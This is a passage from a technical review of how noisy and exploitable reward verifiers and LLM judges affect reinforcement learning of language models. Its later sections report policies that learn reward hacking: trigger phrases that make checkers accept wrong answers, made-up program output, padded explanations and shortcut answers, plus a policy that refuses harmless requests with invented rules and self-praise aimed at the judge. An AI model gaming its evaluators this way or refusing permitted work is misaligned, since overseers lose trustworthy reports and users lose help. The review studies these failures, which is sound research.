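GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the advantages in every group have a variance of 1, unless all the rewards are identical. On average, noise makes up roughly 1/(1 + SNR) of that variance, or about 83% for the judge with an SNR of 0.2. The division also gives a group whose scores differ only slightly advantages as large as those of any other group. Without it, that group would cause only a small update.

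The effect is easy to see on a problem that is too hard for the policy. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong. A correct deterministic verifier gives each of them 0, so the reward causes no update. A judge with a false-positive rate of 5% rewards at least one of them with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

About 28% of such groups contain exactly one false positive. That response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, the same values as if the policy had found its first correct answer. The update makes one wrong answer more likely and the other seven less likely.

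Some training methods discard groups whose rewards are all identical, but a group of wrong responses passes this filter if the judge mistakenly rewards even one of them. This is more likely in larger groups. With 64 responses per group, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the judge would reward at least one response in 96% of the groups where every response is wrong.

Bay and Yearick show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes the multiplier on the update equal to the standard deviation instead of its square. One false positive among eight answers then gives a multiplier of 0.33, two thirds of the maximum of 0.50. Without the division, it would give 0.11, less than half of the maximum of 0.25. On the Big-Math problems, they calculate that problems with extreme solve rates contribute 24.7% of the gradient with the division and 13.9% without it. False positives can most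 easily outnumber correct answers on the hardest of these problems.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division, using 10,000 real user requests and graded scores from a trained reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. With two other rewards that also encouraged diversity, removing it raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5.3 and 3.5 points, while the Arena-Hard win rate rose by 6.6 points in one case and fell by 0.9 in the other. On maths problems, where a rule marked answers right or wrong, the division made little difference.

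These results fit the noise explanation but don't establish it. A trained reward model gives the same response the same score each time, so any noise here came from misjudging responses rather than from scores changing between runs. Li and colleagues did not measure how much noise there was. Removing the division also gives more weight to prompts with a large spread of scores, which could improve training even if the scores were perfect. The Arena-Hard results have margins of error of about three to four points.

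The division also helps when one model is trained on many tasks whose rewards have different scales, as in the *Thomson* project. Chen and colleagues kept it because otherwise the tasks with the most variable rewards would have dominated the updates. However, it also gives a task with a very noisy judge as much influence as one with a reliable verifier.

### How often does an advantage point the right way?

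Noise does the most direct harm when it gives a better-than-average response a negative advantage, or a worse one a positive advantage. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculated how often the sign is correct for a response whose true reward is one standard deviation from the group's average. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the probability is

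$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\text{SNR}}{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and *G* is the group size. For groups of eight, this gives:

| SNR | Probability of the correct sign |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 4 | 98% |

Even when the noise is as large as the signal (an SNR of 1), six out of seven of these advantages have the correct sign. But many responses are closer to the average, where noise flips the sign more easily. At the same SNR, the advantage of a response half a standard deviation from the average has the correct sign only about 70% of the time.

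Zheng and colleagues call their figures a best case, partly because a judge's errors on responses to the same prompt may be correlated. Correlated errors do not always make the results worse, because an error shared equally by the whole group cancels out. But an error that affects only some of the responses, such as those with a particular structure, remains.

A correct sign on most responses still leaves the update noisy, because it combines all of them. Wang and colleagues derived a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient itself, which compares the length of the true gradient for a prompt with the typical error in estimating it from *G* responses. Their limit is

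$$\sqrt{G} \times \frac{\sqrt{\text{observed reward variance}}}{\text{standard deviation of the noise}}$$

A small reward variance therefore means a weak gradient relative to the noise. But the observed variance includes the noise, so this limit never falls below $\sqrt{G}$, even for a judge that scores at random and provides no signal. Because the noise averages to zero, the same proof works with the response spread in place of the observed variance. The limit then becomes $\sqrt{G \times \text{SNR}}$, which is zero for a random judge. For a group of eight and an SNR of 0.2, this new limit is about 1.3, compared with 3.1 for the original. Doubling the new limit would take four times as many responses per prompt. Both limits apply to a single prompt and to advantages without the division. Averaging over the prompts in a training batch reduces the noise further.

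### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

If the judge's errors are independent, each of the eight wrong responses in the group is equally likely to be the false positive. A response gets an advantage of +2.65 when it is the only one the judge accepts, and −0.38 when the judge accepts only one of the others. Its average advantage over all possible outcomes, including several false positives or none, is zero, so independent errors don't push the policy towards any particular kind of wrong answer.

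Random updates that average to zero still move the policy's parameters. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk, in which each update points in a random direction. The expected squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates, so the typical distance grows with the square root of that number. After 10,000 updates, the parameters would be about 100 times as far from the start as after one. Updates that all pointed the same way would take them 10,000 times as far. This explains why a weak but consistent signal can eventually outweigh much stronger noise. The calculation doesn't measure how much the random movement harms the policy's answers.

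Errors that depend on a feature of the response push the policy in a consistent direction. Suppose two of the eight wrong responses end with a confident summary, and the judge accepts each of these with a probability of 20% but never accepts the other six. Its false-positive rate on the group is still 5%, and the chance that it rewards at least one response only rises from 34% to 36%. But the average advantage is now +0.43 for the responses with a summary and −0.14 for the others, so the policy learns to write confident summaries. As these become more common, the false-positive rate rises, and it would reach 20% if every wrong response had one.

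Scoring the same text repeatedly does not reveal errors of this kind. Zheng and colleagues had judges score travel plans for groups of two to eight people, then rewrote each plan in 55 ways that kept its content the same, for example by moving a paragraph or changing the order in which the plan discussed the travellers. At temperature zero, Gemini 3 Flash always gave identical text the same score, but its scores varied between the rewritten versions, with a variance of up to 1.72 on a scale from 1 to 10. Changing only the order of the travellers raised one plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

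An SNR calculated from repeated calls would be infinite for this judge, because the effect of presentation counts as spread between responses rather than noise. In one update, that effect might act much like random noise if good and bad plans were equally likely to use the favoured order. But the policy chooses the order in which it discusses the travellers, so over many updates it could learn to use the order that scores best.

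## How much random error can training tolerate?

Random errors in the reward should slow training without biasing it. To test this, researchers take a verifier they trust, flip some of its rewards at random during training, and score the trained model with the original verifier. They report drops in score ranging from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points.

### Above, at and below zero

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They flipped each response's reward independently, at one rate for correct responses and another for wrong ones. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table gives its score after two passes through the training problems.

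| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

At a J of 0, the model's accuracy barely changed. At a J of −0.1, the verifier accepted 60% of wrong responses and 50% of correct ones, and the model lost nearly all of its ability during training. A developer could easily mistake one verifier for the other, because telling them apart takes about 200 correct and 200 wrong responses, all labelled.

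Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the one with only false positives did worse than the one with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their theory of how fast errors disappear late in training, but that theory predicts faster progress with only false positives. Their formula for the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses fits better. At the model's starting accuracy, it gives a gap of 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. Those values assume large groups, and for the groups of eight in this experiment the gaps are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60. The formula also predicts that the order reverses once the policy is right more than half the time, so false positives may do more harm than false negatives only on hard problems.

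### How much of the gain survives

Other experiments found smaller losses. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained the small open model OLMo-2 1B for 80 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on the short Python exercises of MBPP, rewarding each program by the share of three tests it passed. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on MATH-500. PPO is an older algorithm related to GRPO in which a second network estimates the expected reward.

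The last column below compares the improvement under noisy rewards with the improvement under clean ones. Scores are out of 100.

| Study | Rewards flipped | Clean score | Noisy score | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou | 10% of responses | 51.7 | 51.6 | 99% |
| Hou | 30% of responses, two runs | 51.7 | 48.1 and 50.1 | 61% and 83% |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of responses | 88.4 | 86.3 | 95% |
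| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of groups | 88.4 | 88.3 | 100% |
| Plesner and colleagues | 30% of groups | 88.4 | 87.1 | 97% |
| Plesner and colleagues | 40% of groups | 88.4 | 81.2 | 82% |
| Lv and colleagues | 40% of questions | 75.9 | 72.0 | 95% |

These figures are less exact than they look. Hou had only one clean run, and two runs with 10% flips kept 91% and 106% of its gain on the separate test questions. Lv and colleagues report the best score of each run. With 20% of groups flipped, Plesner and colleagues found an average loss of 0.6 points late in training, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They also never flipped the penalty for leaving out a code block, so the policy always had a reliable training signal for formatting. That may be why the best score in each run still averaged 59.9 with half of the groups flipped, compared with 48.7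 before training.

Hou argues that GRPO removes the effect of random flips on the average update, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change in the scale of the rewards. That would be true only if flips did nothing but shrink the rewards, and they also add noise to the standard deviation. By Rad and colleagues' formula, 10% flips reduce the average advantage gap to 72% of its clean size when the policy is right 18% of the time, and to 80% when it is right 44% of the time. Hou's other two explanations are more convincing. Adam, the optimizer that applies the updates, rescales them by the recent size of the gradient, which compensates for a weaker signal, and the errors average out over 8 responses per problem, 32 problems per step and 80 steps.

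Without averaging, the same error rate does much more damage. Hou also used the noisy verifier to choose the best of 32 answers from the untrained model, where one false positive can be enough to select a wrong answer. With 10% of verdicts flipped, this kept 57% of the improvement that a perfect verifier would have given, and with 30% flipped it kept 14%.

### One flip per response or one per group

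Rad and colleagues flipped the reward of each response separately, as did Hou. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards of all responses to a question together, because they expected separate flips to slow convergence at most and so considered them a weak test. Plesner and colleagues tried both methods and found that separate flips did more harm. For Qwen3 8B, flipping all the rewards for 10% of questions lowered the final score by 0.1 points, while flipping 10% of rewards separately lowered it by 2.1. For GLM4 9B, the score rose by 1.1 points when rewards were flipped together and fell by 4.9 when they were flipped separately. Plesner and colleagues ran the separate flips only once or twice per model, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

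In the earlier example of a group of eight with three correct responses, flipping the whole group reverses the signs of the advantages, from +1.29 and −0.77 to −1.29 and +0.77. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. Plesner and colleagues prove the general rule for a flip rate of *p*, leaving aside clipping and the formatting penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

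Flipping the reward of just one wrong response does less harm to this group. The three correct responses and the false positive get +1.00, and the other four get −1.00. But single flips affect far more groups. If each response has a 10% chance of a flip, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one flip. For groups of sixteen, the size Plesner and colleagues used, the figure is 81%.

Group flips and response flips differ most when every response in a group is correct. Flipping the whole group turns sixteen 1s into sixteen 0s, and identical rewards cause no update in either case. Flipping responses separately gives about 81% of such groups mixed rewards, and the update makes some correct programs less likely. These groups become more common as the policy improves. When the policy is right 90% of the time, group flips at a rate of 10% leave 80% of the average advantage gap, while response flips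 leave only 62% in large groups because the noise increases the standard deviation.

An inconsistent judge produces errors much like the separate flips, since each response gets its own random verdict. A perfectly repeatable verifier can produce them too. Hou computed each flip from the response's text, so identical responses would always have received the same verdict. But long responses sampled at random rarely repeat word for word, so this verifier was no better for training than an inconsistent one. Whether similar responses share the same error therefore matters more than consistency on identical text.

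Group flips only partly resemble a consistently mistaken verifier. A wrong reference answer affects every response to its question, but it usually gives them all 0 instead of reversing their rewards, so it often causes no update. It is also wrong every time the question comes up. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time, and their policy trained on each exercise about 33 times, so most of its updates on any exercise used the right rewards. Lv and colleagues' experiment doesn't test lasting errors either, because in 150 steps the policy trained on only about a third of the 57,000 problems.

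Zhu and Kang tested lasting errors by using a model's own wrong answers as reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report that scores across five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. In a post on the study, the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) explains that earlier work found a loss of only 5% with supposedly all-wrong labels because many of those labels were correct. The loss at 10% is larger than Plesner and colleagues found for group flips, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

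The errors of real rule-based checkers fall between the two kinds of flip. Gupta and Joshi cite a second study by Xin, in which a checker's failures on eight responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. Part of that correlation may reflect the question's difficulty.

### Why some studies find much larger losses

El Mansouri and colleagues found the loss of about 30 points when they flipped rewards independently for each response. Gupta and Joshi report that the losses in that study ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points and depended strongly on the model. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs, with a KL penalty and without clipping, and each of these choices could make noise more harmful.

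If training stops too early, noise that only slows learning can seem to limit the accuracy a model can reach. According to Rad and colleagues, training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. They stopped after two passes through the data, and Hou stopped after 80 steps, probably before their models had finished improving. Lv and colleagues trained until the scores had levelled off, which gave the noisy runs time to catch up.

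With a KL penalty, extra training may not close the gap. Training settles where the penalty's pull towards the starting policy balances the push from the reward. Noise weakens only the push, so in Rad and colleagues' model the policy settles closer to where it began. Rad, Lv, Plesner and their colleagues all trained without the penalty.

Clipping limits how far a batch of misleading rewards can move the policy. When El Mansouri and colleagues restored it in a short test, their result with noisy rewards improved by about 6 points. Clipping can matter even when the rewards are accurate. Hou split each batch into 32 successive updates, so the later updates used responses from an outdated version of the policy. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 6.3 points without clipping and hardly changed with it. The training setup, as well as the flipped rewards, may therefore have contributed to El Mansouri and colleagues'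 losses.

The base model also matters. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions. At that rate J is 0.4, which in theory should only slow learning. But this model can be unstable even without noise. In Plesner and colleagues' clean runs on MBPP, its score peaked at 65.8 and then fell to 50.5. Noise may therefore not be the only cause of the collapse.

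Noisy rewards can also harm a model's performance on tasks it wasn't trained on, and its score on the training task may not show this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on maths with noisy rewards. The model's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

### Random rewards that raise scores

A completely random reward has a J of 0 and should teach the policy nothing. Yet in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Most of Qwen's gains also disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

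Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, because without it the average update from random rewards is exactly zero. Plesner and colleagues show that when half of the groups are flipped, the rewards cancel out while a token's probability stays within the clipping limits, but outside those limits the average update pulls it back. According to Shao and colleagues, this bias strengthens the model's existing tendencies, in this case reasoning by writing code, which happens to work well for Qwen on these problems.

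*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that Qwen had seen the benchmark during its earlier training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Earlier exposure to the benchmark would also explain why the effect mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

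A third explanation is that almost any reward can help a model that is already good at the task. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study that calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model too, but only on two types of task. In the same paper, random rewards did not noticeably change how often Qwen2.5-7B used code, so a change in reasoning style doesn't seem to explain that model's gains.

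Contamination is the explanation with the most direct evidence for Qwen on MATH-500, but the third explanation may also apply. Base models often fail because they don't answer in the expected form, and training can correct this without teaching them any mathematics. In Hou's study, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised OLMo-2's accuracy from 0.08% to 18.3% before any training.

Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Its score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 70.2%, then fell as the responses became too long to finish. This makes their result with 40% of rewards flipped less impressive. Rewarding correct answers, with no flips, raised the peak by only another 5.6 points, and the flips removed 3.8 of those. Hou's experiment is better evidence that training tolerates random errors, because a reward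 for format alone produced only 16% and 30% of the gain in two runs. Most of the improvement there depended on correct rewards, yet flipping 10% of them reduced it only slightly.

Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model. If Qwen2.5-Math reaches similar MATH-500 scores when trained with a rule and with an LLM judge, the two may be equally good rewards, or most of the improvement may have come from something else. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points, so a difference between two reasonable verifiers would be hard to detect. A convincing comparison therefore needs a baseline run with random rewards, a second model family, and a benchmark newer than the models.

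## What happens when the model can learn to trigger the verifier's errors?

Random flips mostly slow training, because they occur regardless of what the policy writes. But the policy can make an exploitable error more common by writing whatever triggers it, such as the confident summary in the earlier example.

Suppose the policy can't solve a problem, but 1% of its responses contain a phrase that makes the verifier accept anything. About 8% of groups of eight responses will include the phrase. If one response in a group has it, that response earns the group's only reward, and the update makes all of its tokens more likely, including the phrase. Once 10% of responses contain the phrase, 57% of groups include it, and at 50% nearly all do. The phrase keeps becoming more frequent until almost every response contains it. All eight rewards are then the same, so the policy learns nothing more about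 the problem.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when this loop takes hold, for an idealised form of training without false negatives. Let $h$, $g$ and $n$ be the directions of parameter change that most increase the log-probability of accepted errors, correct responses and rejected responses, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. That share grows if and only if

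$$(h-g)\cdot(g-n) + q\,\lVert h-g\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so accepted errors tend to lead to more accepted errors. The first term can counteract this, because it is negative when the changes that turn rejected responses into correct ones also move the model away from the accepted errors.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because these sums can be checked exactly, they could add one error at a time to the checker and still measure the true score. Before training, the models solved about 21% and 16% of the sums at the training temperature.

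| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, solved after training | OLMo3-7B, solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

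The two keywords had different effects because the policies behaved differently with each. They put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound calculations, and progress stalled because wrong answers now received the same reward as correct ones. With "python", they wrote something resembling Python code, made up its output and submitted that as the answer.

The policies learned to avoid repeatable false negatives. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the checker's language detector. Both then learned to do the sums, though later than usual.

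Egashira and colleagues next trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They compared the results with two numbers measured before training. One is the phrase's frequency in the model's responses. The other, the conditional advantage, is the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would get from the exact checker. It is positive if those responses are correct more often than others. They describe four of the phrases in detail:

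| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one caused a collapse, in which the policy repeated its instructions instead of answering. Correct responses seldom contained "let me verify", so the phrase became rarer as the policy learned to do the sums. Phrases that accompanied correct work spread even when they started out rare, and training then levelled off. Gupta and Joshi say in summary that the damage follows the product of the two numbers, but the product doesn't fit these cases. It is negative for "let me verify", which did no harm, and positive for "add the first", which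 did some harm.

The policy did not learn to exploit other planted errors. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the rule based on that word had no effect on it. When the checker accepted any response within a certain range of lengths, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30% and training only slowed.

### A trigger that pays half the time

Egashira and colleagues also tested unreliable triggers. When "python" worked 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps to a mediocre score. When it worked 50% of the time, the policies did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with the exact checker.

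Gupta and Joshi's explanation is that the half-rate trigger's conditional advantage was too low. But conditional advantage comes from the exact checker, so it doesn't depend on how often the verifier accepts the trigger. Average reward gives a better explanation. Suppose responses with the trigger are always wrong and the verifier accepts them with probability $q$. Their average reward is $q$, while the average reward of honest attempts is the policy's accuracy $p$. At the start $p$ was about 0.2, so even the half-rate trigger had a higher average reward. But $p$ can rise to about 0.9 on this task, so honest attempts would soon overtake a half-rate trigger that had not yet spread, though they could never overtake one that always works.

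A response can contain the "Certainly" trigger and still be correct, so the policy loses no reward by using it. Among responses that contain it, correct ones receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones receive $q$ on average, so Youden's J is $1 - q$. If the trigger always works, J is 0 and correct responses get no more reward than wrong ones. If it works half the time, J is 0.5 and the policy can keep learning, but more slowly. This is consistent with the experiment, where final scores improved as the trigger became less reliable.

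A repeatable error can therefore be easier to learn than an erratic one. If a judge accepts a trigger at random half the time, the policy can't raise that rate by changing the wording. But when a deterministic verifier accepts half of the responses containing a phrase, the outcome depends on some other feature of those responses, which the policy may also learn to produce. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because making the trigger less reliable also reduced the number of false positives. Inconsistency also gives little protection on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem one time in ten, a trigger that works half the time earns five times as much reward, on average, as trying to solve it.

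### Training against real judges

Policies also learn to exploit errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the same generic opening, which the judge accepted as an answer. With a different judge, 5 of 10 runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into responses with no content, which the policy settled on within about 170 steps. Huang and colleagues found that a policy also exploited a fine-tuned verifier they tested.

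In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them after between 68 and 478 steps, and took longer when the bias had less to do with the task. Agents that use tools can also exploit a judge. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, an agent in training learned to overwhelm the judge by filling its tool calls with increasingly complex code. An extra style check stopped this.

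A judge that reasons before scoring seems harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general user requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the scores, from 0 to 9, of a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others, trained on examples of the reference judge's reasoning, wrote out their own reasoning first. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training small policies for up to 1,200 steps, while GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies on 1,000 separate requests.

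Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up exploiting it. The training judge's scores rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly became rapid.

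Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse harmless requests and add text aimed at the judge, including invented rules that forbade the request and praise for the refusal. It did this in all of the roughly 100 examples they inspected. The reference judge gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

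The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to the baseline's 89.6% of the time, which ranked the policy above Gemini 2.5. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, used similar tactics and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Policies based on two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark.

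How well a judge had agreed with the reference judge before training did not predict these results. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Poor by the end |
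| 8B, reasoning, not taught from the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Poor by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, taught from it | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, taught from it | 89.3 | High |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to be effective. But judges that learn from that reasoning may also acquire the reference judge's blind spots and be fooled by the same tricks. The study had no human ratings, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was real.

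### Deterministic checkers get exploited too

In the logic benchmark mentioned earlier, a model is supposed to find a rule that explains which trains travel east, for instance that trains with a red car do. Because the checker tests only whether the trains are labeled correctly, a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the label-only checker and one with a stricter checker that renamed all the trains and cars before running the rule, so a list of names would fail. For the copy trained with the label-only checker, the rewards from the two checkers matched until about step 250. The label-only reward then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the copy trained with the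 stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. Inconsistent scoring did not cause the gap, because the label-only checker always gives the same output the same score.

Some released models use the same shortcut. GPT-5 nano listed names on 184 of the 250 hardest problems, while GPT-4o never did. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to training with verifiable rewards, although they can only presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two of the three Olmo models they tested never used the shortcut, even though they had received such training. The third, a version of the 32-billion-parameter model given longer reinforcement learning, used it on 13 of 1,000 problems.

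*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found similar effects in other checkers, including those for mathematics, code and JSON tool calls, where realistic bugs led to whole families of wrong outputs being accepted. Simple search and small-scale reinforcement learning could both find these families, so the paper recommends searching for them before training.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* offers the most direct comparison of an LLM judge with flawed programs. In the study, a 4-billion-parameter policy names which of a request's ten features mattered to a fixed rulebook's decision to allow or block it. A program can work out the right features exactly, so the study could track the policy's true score while training it on seven flawed rewards. The true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

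| Reward used for 150 steps | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| LLM judge identifies the features named | 0.865 |
| Rulebook with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 0.692 |
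| Checks only that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

In the last two rows, naming extra features never lowers the reward, so the policy padded its explanations. One response late in training named eight features when only three mattered. In one run from the last row, the flawed reward on new cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Checking only the decision failed because almost every response got it right, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

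The LLM judge did no measurable harm, but this was a single run. The judge, a Claude Haiku model, only listed the features the explanation named, and ordinary code computed the reward from that list. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, padding again lowered the true score in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22.

### Does the structure of errors matter more than their rate?

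Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. A result from Egashira and colleagues supports this. They modified the checker that accepted answers close to the correct one, limiting the wrong answers it accepted to those that were too high, or to those that were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models trained with it did worse.

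Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested the idea while holding the error rate fixed. They used GRPO to train a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. During training, the share of rewarded responses that were wrong fell by 10 percentage points when the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, but rose by 66 points when it was the same for all of them.

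The difference arises because updates on every problem change the same parameters. If the verifier rewards the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the updates reinforce one another. If it rewards that answer on only one, updates from the other 63 make the answer less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the effect disappeared. They also compared two verifier repairs that removed equally many errors. Removing the shared error left the model 8 or 38 points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, depending on the learning rate.

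This may explain why some tests that accept wrong programs do little harm in training. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhang trained a model on the original MBPP tests, wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on other problems did not suffer. The wrong programs that pass one exercise's tests may have little in common with those that pass another's. But nobody has measured how much they have in common in a full-sized language model, and the model in the multiplication experiment had only about 100,000 parameters.

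The error rate still matters. Making the "python" trigger less reliable prevented the collapse, and in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* random misreadings did nearly as much harm as rewards that encouraged padding. Those misreadings were very common, since a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations. The thesis also holds only for the error rate before training. Once a policy uses a trigger in every response, the false-positive rate is close to 100%, which by itself explains why learning stops.

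The evidence is narrower than 58 studies might suggest. The survey's distinction between random and systematic errors comes from arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. The training studies rely heavily on Qwen and rarely use policies above 32 billion parameters. Most of their tasks are mathematical, and several of the main results come from one run or one pairing of policy and judge. Models also differ in how readily they learn to exploit the verifier. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the policy could overwrite its own tests, but only two of eight models learned to do so without having seen examples. The thesis is well supported for small models on short tasks but largely untested for large models and for long agentic tasks.

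### Why accuracy before training misses the problem

Developers usually measure a verifier's accuracy on responses from an untrained policy, which may rarely contain triggers. If 1% of responses contain a phrase that always makes the verifier accept the answer, the phrase adds at most about one percentage point to the error rate. A sample of 200 responses would include about two with the phrase, too few to stand out from the verifier's other mistakes. By the end of training, every response could contain it.

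Testing a verifier before training can be more informative if the test includes the kinds of bad response a policy might learn to write. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested verifiers on explanations written to have padding, missing features and other faults, and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score them too high. The LLM judge chose wrongly 9% of the time and tended to score too low, which correctly suggested that it would do little harm. Verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking. The repeat experiment gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. Such a test can only include faults its designers think of.

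Moya and colleagues prove that a training record of prompts, responses and rewards would be identical whether all the accepted responses were correct or some were wrong. Any automatic alarm based only on that record would therefore go off equally often in both cases. Detecting the errors requires independent information about correctness, such as human checks of some accepted responses.

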